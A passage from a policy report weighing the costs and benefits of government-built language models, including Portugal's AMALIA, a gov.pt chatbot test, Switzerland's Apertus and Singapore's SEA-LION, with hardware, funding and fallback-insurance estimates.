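The local system and the commercial one practically tied. Because the larger Gervásio is a Portuguese version of Llama 3.3, the judge may have favoured wording like its own. The local chatbot also gave no useful answer to 6 percent of the questions it should have handled, because it wrongly classified them as unrelated to public services.

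Searching the portal raised the large Gervásio model's score more than the Portuguese fine-tuning did. The researchers didn't test Llama with search, so the results don't show whether a government needs a Portuguese model. The results do show that a government can replace a commercial assistant with an open model on its own hardware for a narrow job like this one.

That hardware was one machine with ten NVIDIA L40 processors. With 100 people sending requests at once, the large model typically took 23 seconds to write 100 tokens, perhaps 60 words of Portuguese, and 95 percent of users waited no more than 30 seconds. With 500 people, the typical wait was a minute, and 95 percent of users waited no more than 89 seconds. The small model took 1 second and 9.4 seconds in the same tests, but its answers were much worse.

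Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but don't give a sum. At two dollars per GPU hour, the rate used for the training costs given earlier for stronger chips, running a machine with ten processors all year would cost about $175,000. Five such machines, enough to keep the wait for 500 simultaneous users near 30 seconds, would cost about $875,000. Staff and updating the copied pages would cost extra. A national government could afford either sum, though it might be a noticeable expense for a small ministry.

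### AMALIA after its launch

Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, presented AMALIA on 1 July 2026, about a year and a half after the government announced it. According to RTP's *"Quem não arrisca não petisca". Apresentado o Amália* (2026), the model was still in testing and would go to public bodies first, then to everyone else by the end of the year. Montenegro said it was better to try and perhaps fail than to delay.

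Problems appeared within days. *Amália* (Lino, 2026), an opinion column by an economist, reported that the model had failed simple factual questions, including the name of the prime minister. The likely reason is that its knowledge ends in 2023, according to RTP's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais* (2026), and Montenegro became prime minister in April 2024. Retraining the model to fix this would be expensive. A search step like the one in the gov.pt experiment would let it read the current name from an official page.

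In September the government approved a second phase of AMALIA. Amado (2026) reported in *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"* that the first phase received 5.5 million euros from Portugal's share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and that another 1.5 million was planned to 2027. The additional funding was 1.8 million, according to Tek Notícias' *AMÁLIA avança para a próxima fase de desenvolvimento com agentes de IA* (2026). Because the recovery fund was a one-off source, AMALIA needed a new funder within months of its launch. Universities and the national science foundation developed the model, but the state's agency for technological reform, ARTE, now pays for the project and runs it day to day.

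ARTE is also responsible for gov.pt and its commercial chatbot, so it is both the customer of a foreign supplier and the owner of a possible replacement. The government wants AMALIA to help staff at public service counters and to handle speech and images. Its size may be an obstacle, since it has 9 billion weights, about as many as the small Gervásio model, which scored far below the commercial assistant even with search. Nobody has published AMALIA's results on the same test, but ARTE could run it with little work because the questions already exist.

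The government is also considering training the model on material from the national library, the film archive and museums, and wants to negotiate with media companies for access to their recent archives. The older collections would improve the model's knowledge of Portuguese culture, but only the media archives would bring it up to date.

At the end of October the minister for state reform, Gonçalo Matias, told a parliamentary committee that AMALIA was already being used in culture, education, justice and defence. He called it an instrument of digital sovereignty, especially for defence, and said it was not meant to compete with the large commercial models (Andrade, *Gonçalo Matias*, 2026). Without figures for agencies, users or requests, nobody outside the government can tell whether AMALIA is in daily use in these areas or only on trial.

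### How quickly a funded model falls behind

The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that, at release, the larger version of Apertus usually scored below two older free models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.3 had come out nine months before Apertus, and Qwen 2.5 a year before. The Swiss team accepted some of this gap in advance because it aimed to come close to the best open models while respecting data owners' wishes.

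EPFL and its partners released 16 small models called Apertus Mini in June 2026 and Apertus 1.5 in October, 13 months after the first version, slightly longer than commercial developers usually take between versions. By August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 40 times as many weights as the largest first-generation Apertus.

The cost of catching up depends on whether a programme trains its own model or adapts an existing one. Repeating Apertus's original training would take about $12 million of processor time. Including experiments, a new generation would cost $14 million to $48 million, based on the ratio Lu and colleagues cite. AMALIA's 1.8 million euros would cover about a sixth of the final training run, without experiments. Repeating SEA-LION's adaptation of a 70-billion-weight Llama would cost about $150,000, or at most $600,000 with experiments, using the same ratio.

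Switzerland can afford the expensive route partly because it already had the Alps supercomputer. Lu and colleagues explain that the launch of Alps, which has 11,000 suitable processors, triggered the project. Training Apertus took the equivalent of 23 days of Alps's full capacity, which other Swiss researchers could have used. A country without such a machine has to rent or build one each time it wants to keep up.

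Governments also tend to pay for models as projects with an end date. Iceland is unusual in having proposed a separate yearly sum for maintenance. A national programme needs a permanent team, because the next version depends on people who remember how they cleaned the text and which experiments failed. Lu and colleagues add that teams underestimate the software needed for large training runs, which, unlike the processors, they can't buy ready-made.

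### Changes of course and shutdowns

Developers rarely announce the end of an open model, since people can keep downloading the weights long after work on it stops. CNAS suspects that some countries with a single project do not have it running. More often, a programme drops one approach and continues with another.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Singapore's government decided to build its own model, mainly to train people who could do so. The team trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and released them in late 2023. The licence for the original LLaMA, the best-known open model at the time, barred commercial use.

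After Meta and others released strong models on looser terms, the team stopped training its own from scratch. Lu and colleagues explain that it had too little legally usable text to keep pace with the largest models. The second version adapted a foreign model with 8 billion weights, and the third went up to 70 billion. Users in the region then reported that such models cost too much to run, so the fourth came down to 27 billion, though a later release has 120 billion. Within three years the programme had built on models from Meta, Google and NVIDIA.

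Saudi Arabia may be changing course too. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Humain, the state company behind the ALLaM chatbot, presented a new Arabic model from the Chinese developer MiniMax in September 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, Humain has not abandoned ALLaM, its home-grown model, but it chose a foreign developer for its next one, presumably for the same reasons as smaller countries.

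Some public systems are shut down because they give wrong answers. Academia Sinica withdrew its Taiwanese chatbot within days of release because of its answer about National Day. Lu and colleagues report that New York City shut down a legal chatbot that had given unreliable advice, after spending more than $600,000 on it. They conclude that a government without enough data and skill may be safer using a reliable commercial model that searches official documents.

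### What else the money could buy

Critics ask what a national model does better than the alternatives. Lino argues that a country loses sovereignty when it pays for systems that nobody uses, and he wants Portugal to spend its money on well-organised public data and agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He sees a use for a Portuguese model in cultural heritage, public records and linguistic research, but doubts that people will choose it as their everyday tool.

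Having Qwen4-Max read 2,000 tokens of official text and write a 400-token answer costs about half a US cent at Alibaba's price. The budget for AMALIA's second phase would pay for more than 400 million such answers, about 40 for every resident of Portugal. This estimate excludes the cost of building the service around the model, and AMALIA's builders would still need processors to answer the same questions.

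The objection is stronger for poorer countries. The ten countries that first entered CNAS's index in 2026 are all low- or middle-income, including Cambodia, Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea. Vota (2025) argues in *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* that such countries should build applications on existing models and invest in digital skills and regulation. He guesses that perhaps 10 percent of uses, such as military ones, need a locally controlled system.

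To support his approach, Vota reports that Intelehealth, the telemedicine organisation he speaks for, halved the time to diagnosis with foreign models tuned to local conditions. He does not explain how it measured this. His cost comparisons also have little relevance to many programmes. He compares Europe's $2 billion computing project with the $100 billion that four American companies spent in six months, but a country that adapts an open model does not need to spend either amount. Votee AI, a private company in Hong Kong, says it trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000.

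Vota recommends fine-tuning open models for local languages, which is what many sovereign programmes do. The builders of SEA-LION and Apertus similarly advise governments with few resources to concentrate on post-training an existing open model. The disagreement is over training from scratch and over computing centres, which make up most of the new projects.

Data and speech tools go out of date more slowly than models. Microsoft used Iceland's speech recordings in a product, and TAIDE's builders reused their text when a better base model appeared. Speech tools also reach people who can't read or type easily, a larger group in many poor countries than in Switzerland. But people can't get answers from a corpus until someone trains a model on it, and foreign companies may never do so for a small or poor market. The Nigerian model recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.6, which suggests that a cheap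 local model is no quick remedy.

### Evidence for the promised benefits

Supporters reply that a modest model provides benefits that a subscription doesn't. They usually cite trained people, bargaining power, a fallback if a supplier cuts access, and a safe place for secret data.

The best-supported benefit of national programmes is the people they train. SEA-LION's team began with two small models and later adapted very large ones, and its partners in Thailand and Indonesia took part in training and made local versions. Eurotra failed to deliver a product but left behind a research community. However, no programme has published how many of the people it trained stayed in the country or in public service, and nobody has shown that building a whole model trains people better than adapting one, which is much cheaper.

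The claim that domestic capability strengthens a country's bargaining position with foreign suppliers is so far only an assertion. Lu and colleagues write that it may, but give no example. Iceland, without a strong model of its own, persuaded OpenAI to improve its models' Icelandic by offering text, volunteers and a visit from its president. This suggests that language data is at least as useful in bargaining as a model, though perhaps only for a country that asks for better support and doesn't insist on ownership.

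One reason to maintain a national model is to have a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts off access. Pak-Sun Ting, the founder of Votee, told Gordon that nobody wants to be "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off". He sells an alternative, but the American government's temporary ban on one of Anthropic's models makes the worry reasonable. Branco and colleagues showed that a local system can match a commercial assistant on a narrow task. No government is known to have switched a public service to its national model after losing access to a foreign one.

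A fallback can be judged like an insurance policy. It is worth its yearly cost if that cost is less than

chance of a cut-off in a year × loss from a cut-off × share of the loss that the model would prevent

Suppose, as an invented example, that losing access to foreign models would cost Portugal's administration 100 million euros and that AMALIA would prevent half of that loss. At 1.8 million euros a year, AMALIA would pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off were above 3.6 percent a year. But the government could also keep a copy of a strong foreign open model on its own servers for little more than the price of storage. If that copy prevented 40 percent of the loss, AMALIA would prevent only another 10 percent, and the chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 18 percent a year. The case for a national model as insurance therefore depends mainly on how much it adds to the open models a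 country can already download. It gets stronger if those models stop being released or carry risks that a defence ministry can't accept.

Ticino has shown that a national model can be used with secret data. The canton protects its documents by running the software itself, and a foreign open model on the same machine would protect them equally well. A purchased model can also protect data inside a controlled environment. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency for adult training, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter with a purchased model and keeps the records in its own database. Lu and colleagues report that the work is 62.5 times faster than before and that the model's supplier sees none of the citizens' information. A model whose training text is known has an advantage where hidden behaviour would be dangerous, such as in defence. AMALIA is supposed to serve that purpose, and its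 first test would be a published account of what the armed forces use it for, as far as secrecy allows.
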